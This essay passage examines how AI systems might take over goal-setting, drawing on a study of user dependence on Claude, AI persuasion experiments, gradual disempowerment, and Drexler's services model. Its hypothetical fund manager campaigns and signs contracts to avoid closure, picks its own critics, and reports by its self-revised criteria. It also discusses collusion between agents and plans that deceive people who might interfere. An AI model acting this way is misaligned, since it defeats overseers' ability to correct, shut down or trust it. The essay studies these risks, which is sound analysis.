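An AI adviser can also take over the choice of goals while the person it advises, say Anna, keeps her job. Anna gains most from the adviser if she makes up her own mind first and then thinks again wherever the advice differs from her view, but that takes time. If she reads the advice first and it usually seems sensible, she'll be tempted not to form her own view, and then she won't notice where she would have disagreed.

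*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of such dependence in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from about a week in December 2025. One Claude model screened out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. Another rated the rest for three risks: that the conversation would distort the user's beliefs, that Claude's value judgments would replace the user's own, and that Claude would take over actions that ought to express the user's values. The last two are the most relevant to goal-setting.

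| Finding | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe risk of distorted beliefs | 0.076%, or about 1 in 1,300 |
| Severe risk to value judgments, and to actions | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 for each |
| Moderate or severe risk of any kind, in conversations about relationships and lifestyle | About 8% |
| The same, in conversations about software development | Below 1% |
| Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% |
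| Signs that a user had acted against her own values | 0.018% |

In the severe cases, users asked what to do at every turn and accepted Claude's answers. Some sent romantic messages exactly as Claude had written them, and a few later regretted it ("it wasn't me"). Others asked Claude to judge their partners, and Claude called the partners toxic and told the users to leave them.

These rates are low, but a service with 100 million conversations a day would still have between 10,000 and 100,000 with a severe risk to value judgments. The rates are also rough because Claude rated the conversations, though in a validation test over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale.

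Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with a moderate or severe risk, though less often when they had visibly acted on the advice and regretted it. A company that relies on users' ratings would therefore get little warning. Sharma and colleagues also tested a model of the kind that Anthropic uses to score answers during training, and found that its scores did little to encourage or discourage such behaviour.

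In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, the risks became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The increase may reflect a change in who gives ratings or in how freely people confide in Claude, but Sharma and colleagues don't claim to know the cause.

The study shows that some people hand personal decisions to a chatbot. It can't show that they become worse at making them, because it looked at separate conversations rather than following people over time. It also can't show what they would have done without the chatbot. Someone who asks Claude whether to leave her husband might otherwise have relied on another source, such as a horoscope.

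Losing a skill doesn't always matter. Sharma and colleagues point out that people who navigate by GPS can no longer steer by the stars but are no less in charge of where they go. But losing the ability to tell what one cares about would matter.

Gwern argues that out-of-practice overseers eventually introduce more mistakes than they correct. Suppose an AI planner makes 10 bad choices in 100, and its overseer corrects 6 of them but spoils 2 good ones, leaving 4 fewer bad choices overall. Years later the planner makes only 3 bad choices in 100. The overseer, now out of practice, corrects 1 and still spoils 2, so the plans would be better without her. Most of this change comes from the planner's improvement, because even with her old skill she would correct only about 2 of the 3 bad choices and still spoil 2 good ones. Gwern's examples, such as pilots watching an autopilot, concern the control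 of machines. The pattern could plausibly extend to judgments about what is worth pursuing, but the examples don't cover such judgments.

### Changing what people want

Someone who never asks an AI system for advice can still come to want something different after talking to one. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on how well AI changes minds, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The researchers were mainly from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the University of Oxford.

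In three of them, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell them whether they were talking to a person or a machine. The human persuaders had every reason to try hard, since the best in most groups could win £1,000. AI still moved people further than any group did:

| Human persuaders | AI's lead, in points |
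|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 8.2 |
| The best of 1,154 people in a persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Professional fundraisers | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 4.6 |
| The debaters after coaching on the AI that beat them | 4.1 |

AI's lead seems to come from volume. It wrote about 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and message length, it did no better than the coached debaters. Conversations with more factual claims changed more minds. The accuracy of those claims made little difference, and people could hardly tell which ones were false.

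In the fourth experiment, people decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. Talking to AI raised the average gift by 21 pence compared with a neutral chat, and talking to a professional fundraiser raised it by about 7 pence.

Most of these effects wore off. In September 2026 the researchers contacted everyone again, and 2,782 people from the first three experiments answered. After five to ten months, AI's effect on them had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The researchers also found no detectable effect on donations after four and a half months.

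The study shows that AI can change opinions, but not that it changes lasting ends. Suppose Anna's agreement with a plan to build houses on farmland rises from 40 to 53. She may have learned that rents are higher than she thought, and still want her children to live nearby, as she always has. A change in agreement with a policy doesn't show whether someone has a new end or a new belief about the means. Moral views are closer to ends than policy opinions are, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Landes, Francis and Everett as evidence that AI can change those too. Its title says that people defer to AI moral advice, "but not blindly".

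The AI had also been instructed to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues worry that influence would go to whoever owns or can afford the best systems. If so, people would be adopting the goals of a company or party rather than those of a machine. The experiments didn't test the different case of a system that shifts what people want without anyone intending it.

People talk to AI assistants repeatedly, and whether many small effects add up over the years is an open question. If they do, asking people whether they are happy with their choices would be a poor check. Anna might be delighted with the camping trip because her party program had made camping sound appealing for three years.

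### Institutions that no longer need people

People could keep their own goals and judgment and still lose the power to act on them. Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that states, companies and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people. A state needs taxpayers and officials, and a company needs workers. As AI takes over these roles, people lose the leverage the roles gave them.

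Suppose a city gets 80% of its revenue from people who work there. If it neglects its schools and a tenth of those workers leave, revenue falls by 8%. If AI-run businesses come to pay most of the taxes and the workers' share drops to 20%, the same departures reduce revenue by only 2%. An AI planner told to protect revenue would then reasonably rank a power station above a school. The planner would be doing what the council asked, and the council would still approve the budget.

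Kulveit and colleagues expect such changes to reinforce each other. Companies with few workers could pay for lobbying and for media that praise automation, and voters might then accept laws that favour more of it. No AI system has to seek power for this to happen, so they conclude that making each system do what its developers intend wouldn't be enough to prevent it.

*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares this future to states that live on oil and need little of their citizens' work. The comparison is useful, but the paper overstates it by claiming that most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Norway also earns a great deal from oil, yet it looks after its citizens well. It was already a democracy when it found the oil, which suggests that institutions can keep serving people even when they don't need their work.

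*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critical blog post, objects that handing decisions to AI could be very good if the AI is aligned, meaning it reliably does what people intend. The post argues that refusing to do so might be a grave mistake, because people are often selfish and incompetent. It also suggests that people could deal with the problems as they appear, and guesses that these problems are "10X less likely" than an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. Critics add that people would own the AI systems and could have them invest and argue on their behalf.

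Defenders reply that ownership depends on a state that enforces it. A worker who loses her savings can still earn a wage, but someone who lives on dividends has no other income if she loses her shares. They add that an AI system aligned with a tax office could serve it faithfully while voters and ministers had little say, much as Britain collects taxes in the name of a king who doesn't set them. Critics answer that English kings lost that power through civil war and revolution, not gradual, unnoticed change.

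A reader of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* thinks corrigible AI would solve the problem. A corrigible system is usually one that lets people correct it or shut it down. This would help a great deal against the first two routes if someone notices the change and wants to reverse it, but a company that is earning more than ever may not want to.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that these scenarios show society sliding toward disaster without meaningful opposition, and that they include feedback that makes things worse but none that slows the process. He thinks people respond to what they expect of a technology as well as to its effects, so the prospect of powerful AI could cause major conflict before the AI arrives. This is a fair criticism of any forecast that treats the drift as inevitable. But people resist visible losses, such as losing a job,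 more readily than advice they enjoy, and users in the Claude study rated the riskier conversations highly.

Some parts of the argument are better supported than others. AI is visibly taking over more work, and people do defer to it on some personal matters. The claim that institutions would serve people less once they needed people less is a conjecture based on analogies, some for it and some against it. The claim that the economic, cultural and political losses would worsen each other is even more speculative.

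### Law, customers and owners

Law can raise the value of a human decision. The toy company would keep its manager if choosing without her exposed it to more than £320,000 a year in expected damages, which would outweigh her £250,000 shortfall plus the £70,000 gain from a signature alone. But a law that requires only a human signature gives the company a reason to pay someone just to sign. To protect human choice itself, a court would have to ask whether the person saw real alternatives and had time to compare them.

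Customers may want people to make certain decisions, but this preference seems fragile. In Meincke and colleagues' experiment, the preference for a human adviser disappeared among people who had read unlabelled advice from both a person and an AI. It may be more durable where people care who is responsible, as with a judge or a surgeon.

Owners of AI systems have a strong interest in controlling them, since they don't want their property to pursue its own goals. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) argues for giving autonomous systems clear owners, because people tend to neglect or misuse property when nobody knows whose it is. *How to Count AIs* (2026) considers companies in which AI agents would work for human owners, and expects an owner to resist spending the company's assets on "the AI's whims". But it adds that the owner of a successful company might rationally pay the AI a salary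 by letting it use some assets for its own goals. An owner who cares mainly about returns may also be happy to let AI choose every project, and use her control to protect her profit, which is only one of the many goals people have.

All of these forces depend on people being able to enforce them. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) formally models what happens once people have no leverage left. Contracts and property rights hold only while an AI gains more from trading with people than from breaking the rules. Laws could still protect people after that, but only if another AI that cares about people, or a constraint built into the AI itself, enforced them.

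That makes timing important. One reader doubts the full scenario in *Gradual Disempowerment*, partly because they expect AI systems to be honest enough for people to trust their measurements, but concedes that this safeguard would be hard to regain once lost. The toy company could rehire a manager next year if it regretted letting her go, but this would be harder in twenty years, when nobody would have recent experience choosing toys for a living.

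## What becomes of the services model when a service sets the goals

The toy company let an AI system choose its toys, but its owners still supplied the aim, which was profit. Drexler's services model looks safe largely because aims like this come from outside the service. If a service's job is to decide what is worth doing, it is less clear what the client supplies or when the job is finished.

The safety case for services rests on four properties:

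- Each task has limits on its scope, time and resources.
- Ends come from outside the system that does the work.
- Separate systems do different parts of the work, and compete with or criticise one another.
- No system has aims that outlast its task.

How many of these survive depends on how much of the goal-setting people hand over, and on what terms.

### One laboratory, four arrangements

Irene directs a public laboratory that develops new materials. Her budget of £10 million a year pays for about twenty projects. The ministry that funds the laboratory wants materials that are useful, cheap and safe to handle.

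At first Irene uses an AI service as an *adviser*. Every January she sends it the ministry's aims, her budget and last year's results, and it sends back forty proposals with estimated costs and benefits. She picks twenty and approves the spending. The service keeps nothing from one January to the next, because the laboratory's own records contain everything it needs. She can stop it by no longer asking for proposals. This is close to what Drexler recommends in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, where competing models propose plans, people choose among them while AI systems point out problems and trade-offs, and specialised systems carry out bounded tasks.

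Next Irene makes the service her *delegate*, with a standing mandate for one year. It may fund work on batteries, magnets and water filters and spend up to £2 million on any one project, but it may not start anything that needs a new building. Within those limits, it picks the projects and commits the money itself. The mandate and the projects under way persist from month to month, but the service doesn't need a memory of its own. Irene can cancel the mandate at any time, and it lapses in December unless she renews it.

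Then the ministry starts paying the £10 million into a fund each year and makes the service its *fund manager*, with no end date. Unspent money carries over. The fund manager hires other services to simulate crystals, run robotic experiments, draw up contracts and check its plans, and it keeps notes on how well each one did. The ministry provides only money and a short statement of purpose, but savings, notes and contracts now persist for years. The ministry can freeze the fund, but that would break contracts and waste half-finished experiments, and the ministry would need someone who understood the programme well enough to take over.

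Finally, the ministry lets the fund manager revise its own criteria for judging projects. After some years, this *self-revising fund manager* finds that it can seldom predict which materials will be useful, but that projects with large sets of measurements help later projects succeed. So it gives more weight to measurements and less to usefulness. A good human director might do the same. But the criteria no longer come from the ministry, and the fund manager also writes the annual report, in which it measures success by the new criteria. The ministry can still freeze the fund, but it has less information to help it decide whether to do so.

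In *Book Review* (2019), the blogger Scott Alexander discusses Drexler's report and describes the AI researcher Paul Christiano's related worry that AI services may be better at meeting objective criteria, such as clicks or profit, than vague ones, such as real value to users. A service that revises its own criteria could drift toward the objective ones, because they are easier to measure.

| Property | Adviser | Delegate | Fund manager | Self-revising fund manager |
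|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded tasks | Yes | Yes, one year at a time | Only for the services it hires | Only for the services it hires |
| Ends from outside | Yes, though the service writes the menu | The criteria, but not the projects | The criteria, but not the projects | Only the original criteria |
| Separate, competing systems | Yes | Yes, if Irene picks the critics | Doubtful, because it hires its own critics | Doubtful, and it also sets the standard they apply |
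| No lasting aims | Yes | Yes, if the mandate really ends | No | No, and the aims can change |

Letting a service choose goals therefore doesn't by itself undo the safety case, since the delegate picks every project and still keeps most of the four properties. The safety case changes more when money and plans carry over indefinitely.

### How a longer horizon changes the best plan

Making the delegate a fund manager may look like a change in bookkeeping, but it changes which plans are best. Let £1 million spent on projects produce one unit of useful results. A testing robot costs £2 million and would make every later year's £10 million go 10% further. If the delegate counts only this year's results, buying the robot costs 2 units and gains nothing. A fund manager that counts results over *T* years gains one unit in each of the *T* − 1 later years, so it should buy the robot when

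*T* − 1 > 2

which means any period longer than three years. The laboratory probably ought to have the robot, so the short mandate has a real cost, and Irene has to make purchases like this one herself.

The same reasoning also favours less welcome purchases. Say there is a 5% chance each year that the ministry closes the fund. The fund then lasts 20 years on average and produces 200 units. If a £1 million publicity campaign lowered the chance to 4% for good, the fund would last 25 years on average and produce 250. No materials project on the list offers 50 units for £1 million. The fund manager would favour the campaign even without any wish to survive, as long as it counts results from all future years.

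Irene could forbid publicity campaigns. But the fund manager might then sign ten-year contracts that make closure expensive, and she would have to think of that too. (Human directors also do such things, which is one reason ministries audit them.)

Drexler expects some of this. He writes that subgoals such as acquiring resources can arise in systems of services as *tropisms*, a biologist's word for tendencies like a plant's growth toward light. He argues that a system with tropisms isn't equivalent to an agent with a will. That may be right, but the difference will matter little to the ministry if the fund becomes impossible to close.

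Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who summarised Drexler's report in 2019, suggested that one could combine bounded services without bringing these subgoals back. In his example, one program thinks for an hour and writes a plan, and another carries out its next step. A reader asked why a plan to cure cancer couldn't include deceiving people who might interfere, even if the planner stopped after an hour. Shah accepted the objection. He still thought the problem would be easier to handle, because the dangerous subgoals would belong to the plan and not to the service, but he couldn't really say why.

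One possible reason is that people can read a plan. Irene could see the publicity campaign among her adviser's forty proposals and cross it out. The fund manager may act on its plans without anyone reading them first, so this advantage depends more on whether someone reads the plans in time than on how the planning program works.

### When the whole is an agent and no part is

The fund manager could itself consist of small services. One program writes proposals, another compares them, a third places orders, and a fourth checks the results. Each runs for an hour and shuts down, and all four read the ministry's statement of purpose from the same file.

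Now the only supplier of a rare metal goes bankrupt. The checking program reports this, the proposing program suggests a battery without the metal, and the ordering program finds a new supplier. The laboratory is still working toward a better battery, although none of its programs has run for more than an hour. The four programs and the file together make an agent because they keep choosing actions that serve one outcome.

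A practical test of whether a system is an agent is to block its route to an outcome and see whether it finds another without being asked. The adviser fails this test, because it does nothing until Irene sends another request. Her laboratory may still count as an agent, as a company does, but she is the part of it that maintains its aim from one year to the next. The delegate can keep passing the test for up to a year, and the fund manager can do so for as long as the money lasts, which makes the fund manager an agent to a much greater degree.

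This affects what it means to keep a person in charge. Shah expected people to keep making nearly all important decisions for a long time, roughly as he used Google Maps, following its directions but checking that it wasn't sending him down a closed road. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, had called Drexler's ideas important but doubted many of the conclusions. He thought Shah's arrangement was equivalent to an AI system acting on its own while a person stands ready to stop it, with the system like a chief executive and the people like a board of directors.

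Shah answered that people have significant control over chief executives, at least compared with a superintelligent agent pursuing a long-term goal. That is fair, but the amount of control depends on what happens if the overseer does nothing. Irene reviews her delegate every December, and it stops unless she renews it. The ministry's fund manager continues until the ministry intervenes, which might not happen until something has visibly gone wrong.

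Some writers think that long, difficult projects always need some kind of agent. *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* argues that the more a system's success depends on making long-term plans and revising them when the unexpected happens, the more the system will act as though it wants things. *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?* adds that tenacious individuals and institutions produced humanity's large achievements in science and engineering, and that a mind probably couldn't match those achievements without some tenacity of its own.

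Drexler uses institutions as evidence for the other side. He points out that spacecraft reach the Moon although no single person understands everything and no unified agent controls the whole. The two claims are compatible, because a space agency can be tenacious even if most of its departments only do what someone asks of them. Its leaders and funders keep the project going after a failed launch, and Irene does the same for her laboratory while the service only advises her. So the argument from tenacity shows that something in the programme has to persist, but not that it has to be the AI.

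Tenacity is also part of what makes an agent useful. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) traces the usefulness and the risks of AI agents to the same features. People often can't specify every plan and subgoal in advance, so they give a system a goal and let it work out the rest. Irene would save less time with a fund manager that stopped to ask her what to do whenever a supplier failed.

### Whether many services add up to one maximiser

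Drexler devotes a chapter to arguing that a system of AI services is not equivalent to an agent that maximises a utility function. He disputes the assumption, which he found widespread in AI safety, that a group of rational systems will act as one such agent.

A theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern lends support to the assumption. If a system's choices are consistent in certain ways, it chooses as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. Drexler replies that meeting these conditions can mean very little. A system that never acts meets them, and so does one that acts only once, because neither can contradict itself. A translation program could also meet them without having any preference about what happens after it finishes.

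Groups may not even be consistent. Three services rank Irene's research areas:

| Service | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts usefulness | Batteries | Magnets | Filters |
| Estimates cost | Magnets | Filters | Batteries |
| Checks safety | Filters | Batteries | Magnets |

Two of the three services prefer batteries to magnets, two prefer magnets to filters, and two prefer filters to batteries. Although each service's preferences are consistent, no utility function could produce these majorities, because batteries would have to score higher than magnets, magnets higher than filters, and filters higher than batteries.

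Drexler argues that such disagreement is useful to a client. Irene can have one service criticise another's proposal, or ignore a service and ask its competitor. Someone who models all the services as a single agent overlooks these options.

The argument works well for the adviser but less well for the fund manager, because it has to turn conflicting advice into spending. If the fund manager gives each project a single score and funds the highest, the circle disappears and its spending maximises something. The services it hires may still disagree, just as a company's departments may disagree while its owner pursues profit.

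Competition also protects people less when the fund manager chooses the competitors. Suppose five critics would each independently reject a bad plan 60% of the time. The plan gets through about 1% of the time if all five must approve it, but about 92% of the time if the fund manager can ask one critic after another until one approves. So having many critics protects people only if someone other than the fund manager decides who they are and how many must agree.

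Separate systems might also cooperate against their client. Drexler thinks people can easily prevent such collusion by giving systems opposing roles, training them differently and limiting their communication. The agents that attacked Hugging Face communicated despite OpenAI's attempt to keep them apart, which shows that somebody has to enforce the separation. The incident doesn't refute Drexler, because those agents weren't given the job of criticising one another.

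Even if the fund manager had no consistent utility function, it could still be dangerous. A government whose ministries disagree doesn't have one either, and it can still start a war. Drexler's chapter shows that we can't infer one maximiser from many capable services, but it doesn't show that a particular combination is harmless. Drexler acknowledges this, writing that people could combine services into a single general agent and that the unintended emergence of harmful agent behaviour "must be a real concern".

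The self-revising fund manager raises a different problem because it sets its own goals. In Drexler's 2023 *open agency* model, people give goals as prompts to several planning models, other systems help compare the plans, and task-focused agents carry out the chosen one in small steps. An agent with its own goal might resist a change to it, whereas a planning model plans for whatever goal is in the next prompt. This is an advantage as long as someone else writes the prompt. When the fund manager writes it, this year's criteria depend on the judgments it made using last year's.

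Drexler also says that the open agency model describes roles, not the systems that fill them, and that capable models could in principle fill any or all of those roles. In his later essays, people choose among the plans. But a ministry could have a model make that choice and keep the rest of the structure, including the critics, the budgets and the monitoring. It would still look like an open agency, but nobody outside it would choose the goals.

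### The critics of 2019 and Drexler's later essays

In one of his objections, Ngo anticipated the case of the fund manager. He argued that even if every narrow service is bounded, combining them to handle new tasks requires a broad understanding of the world. An overseer service trained to do this could be dangerous if it had goals of its own, because it could use the other services to achieve them. Shah thought Drexler would answer that the overseer could also consist of bounded services. Ngo and Shah agreed that much depends on how well one can divide such work without losing performance.

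Ngo also argued from the one known example of general intelligence, humans, who are individuals pursuing open-ended goals. Shah thought the history of technology was a better guide, because engineers usually improve things piece by piece. But Shah also thought that unified agents seemed to work better than collections of services, and that Drexler had paid too little attention to one way such agents might arise, in which developers train a system by trial and error in a very complex environment. The system might learn long-term planning because success there requires it.

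Alexander was more sympathetic to Drexler but had three doubts. First, some tasks, such as planning a defence against nuclear attack, have few past examples and call for something like common sense. Alexander wondered whether a system with that ability could still be a service, as Drexler says. Second, agents might be easier to train than services. Third, it may be hard to separate thinking from agency, because a thinker has to decide what to look at, which books to read and whose advice to seek. The third doubt is the most relevant to goal-setting, because Irene's adviser has to choose which possibilities to investigate before it can propose anything.

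Drexler disputed the belief that a single agent would be simpler or more efficient, arguing that it only looks simpler because people imagine its workings hidden inside a box. A system that translates, designs and plans needs the means to do each, whether or not people call it one agent.

He later acknowledged that language models weakened this reply. He had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, but one language model can translate, summarise and write code. He wrote that this "significantly (but not decisively)" undercut his argument from complexity, and that general agents might be easier to build than he had thought. But language models also learned a great deal about the world by predicting text, without first having to act in it. That made him less worried about the kind of training Shah had in mind, though developers have since added a lot of trial-and-error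 training on long tasks.

The concession about general agents also affects the part of his 2019 case where he had hoped that powerful services would arrive well before powerful agents, giving people time to prepare defences against the agents. One reader of Shah's summary asked what would stop people from connecting a planning service to an executing service as soon as both existed. The fund manager needs little more than those two connected services and a bank account.

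Drexler has since developed his position in the essay series *AI Prospects*. In *Why intelligence isn't a thing*, he accepts that people could build powerful AI agents, but calls their value "surprisingly small" because other ways to organise the same intelligence are equally capable and easier to manage. In Import AI's *My agents are working. Are yours?* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark credits him with seeing, before ChatGPT, that people would first encounter powerful AI as a collection of interacting services rather than as one inscrutable agent.

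*The Resource Frame*, which Drexler revised in January 2026, offers a reply to arguments that, like Ngo's, reason from human intelligence. Evolution selects whole organisms that survive and reproduce, so self-preservation underlies everything else they do. Developers select a model's internal settings for how well it performs tasks, and they don't reward its survival. Drexler therefore expects AI systems to have no built-in survival drive by default. They can still acquire lasting goals in other ways, for instance by imitating the people in their training data or by being designed to maintain a goal. He calls this *contingent agency* and thinks people can avoid it through training, design and governance.

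The fund manager is a case of contingent agency on this account, since the ministry deliberately gave it a lasting goal. But Drexler's own principle, that "what selects determines what survives", could make the problem worse if there were many such funds. Suppose half of them campaign to stay open and have a 95% chance of surviving each year, while the rest have 90%. After twenty years, about 36% of the campaigners and 12% of the others remain, so three quarters of the surviving funds are campaigners. Selection has acted on whole funds much as evolution acts on organisms, even though nobody trained any model to preserve itself. Drexler seems aware of this, since he lists "profit maximization by AI/corporate entities" among the worse routes to contingent agency.

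He also says the burden of proof is uneven. Those who think advanced AI must become a dangerous agent need to show this for every sufficiently capable system, while he needs only one workable alternative. That is a correct reply to them. Irene's adviser may be such an alternative, however capable it becomes. But the ministry could choose a fund manager anyway, and predicting whether it will requires looking at incentives and competition. Alexander suspected that if services were less effective than agents, there would eventually be pressure to build agents.

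One reader, in a discussion of *How and why to read Drexler on AI*, couldn't see why calling intelligence a resource means that superintelligent systems needn't be agents. The complaint has some merit, because money is a resource too, and people can spend it case by case or put it into a trust that outlives them. Calling intelligence a resource shows that people can use it without creating an agent, but they still have to decide to use it that way.

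### If AI chose ends well

Goals set from outside have so far counted as a safeguard, but they would also have a drawback if an AI system chose good goals itself. The ministry's criteria might exclude a material that would do far more good than any battery, and Irene might turn down a project whose value she can't see. Goals set from outside also don't protect against a bad client, such as the landlord who wanted to discriminate, whereas a system with good goals of its own might refuse to help.

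How much this matters depends on how likely the system's ends are to be good. Let *p* be the chance that they are, *G* the gain from letting the system set its own criteria if so, and *L* the loss if not. Letting it do so is worthwhile on average when

*pG* > (1 − *p*)*L*, or *p* > *L*/(*G* + *L*)

If the gain would be 30 units and the loss 60, *p* has to be above 67%. If the loss would be 1,000 units, perhaps because the system spends years on something dangerous that nobody can undo, *p* has to be above 97%. If people could notice the mistake early and limit the loss to 100 units, *p* would only have to be above 77%. So the case for letting a system choose its own goals is much stronger where people can still stop it.

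The argument for dropping outside ends assumes that the system's ends can be better than the ones people give it. If "better" means closer to what the public would want if it knew more, the system is still serving outside ends, and has only replaced the ministry's wording with a better estimate of what people want. Outside ends are a drawback in themselves only if some ends are worth pursuing whatever the public would want. The argument also assumes that the system will pursue the better ends, not just know what they are, and that people can confirm this before they hand over the fund. Even then, the public might have a right to choose worse projects with its own money.

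The goals also have to stay good. If each revision of the criteria has a 99% chance of leaving them sound, and nothing repairs a bad revision, they have about a 61% chance of still being sound after fifty revisions. A system with good goals would try to check its revisions, but it would use the same judgment that produced them. An outside client can make mistakes too, but may notice some that the system misses.

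Keeping the ends outside the system would also give up less value than it first seems to, because an adviser can propose new criteria as well as new projects. Suppose the ministry would accept 80% of the good revisions, measured by their value, and reject the bad ones. It would then lose only 6 of the 30 units by keeping the decision. With a possible loss of 60, letting the system revise its own criteria would be worthwhile only if the chance that its ends are good were above 91%, rather than 67%. If the ministry rejected nearly every good revision because it couldn't follow the reasons, the threshold would fall back toward 67%.
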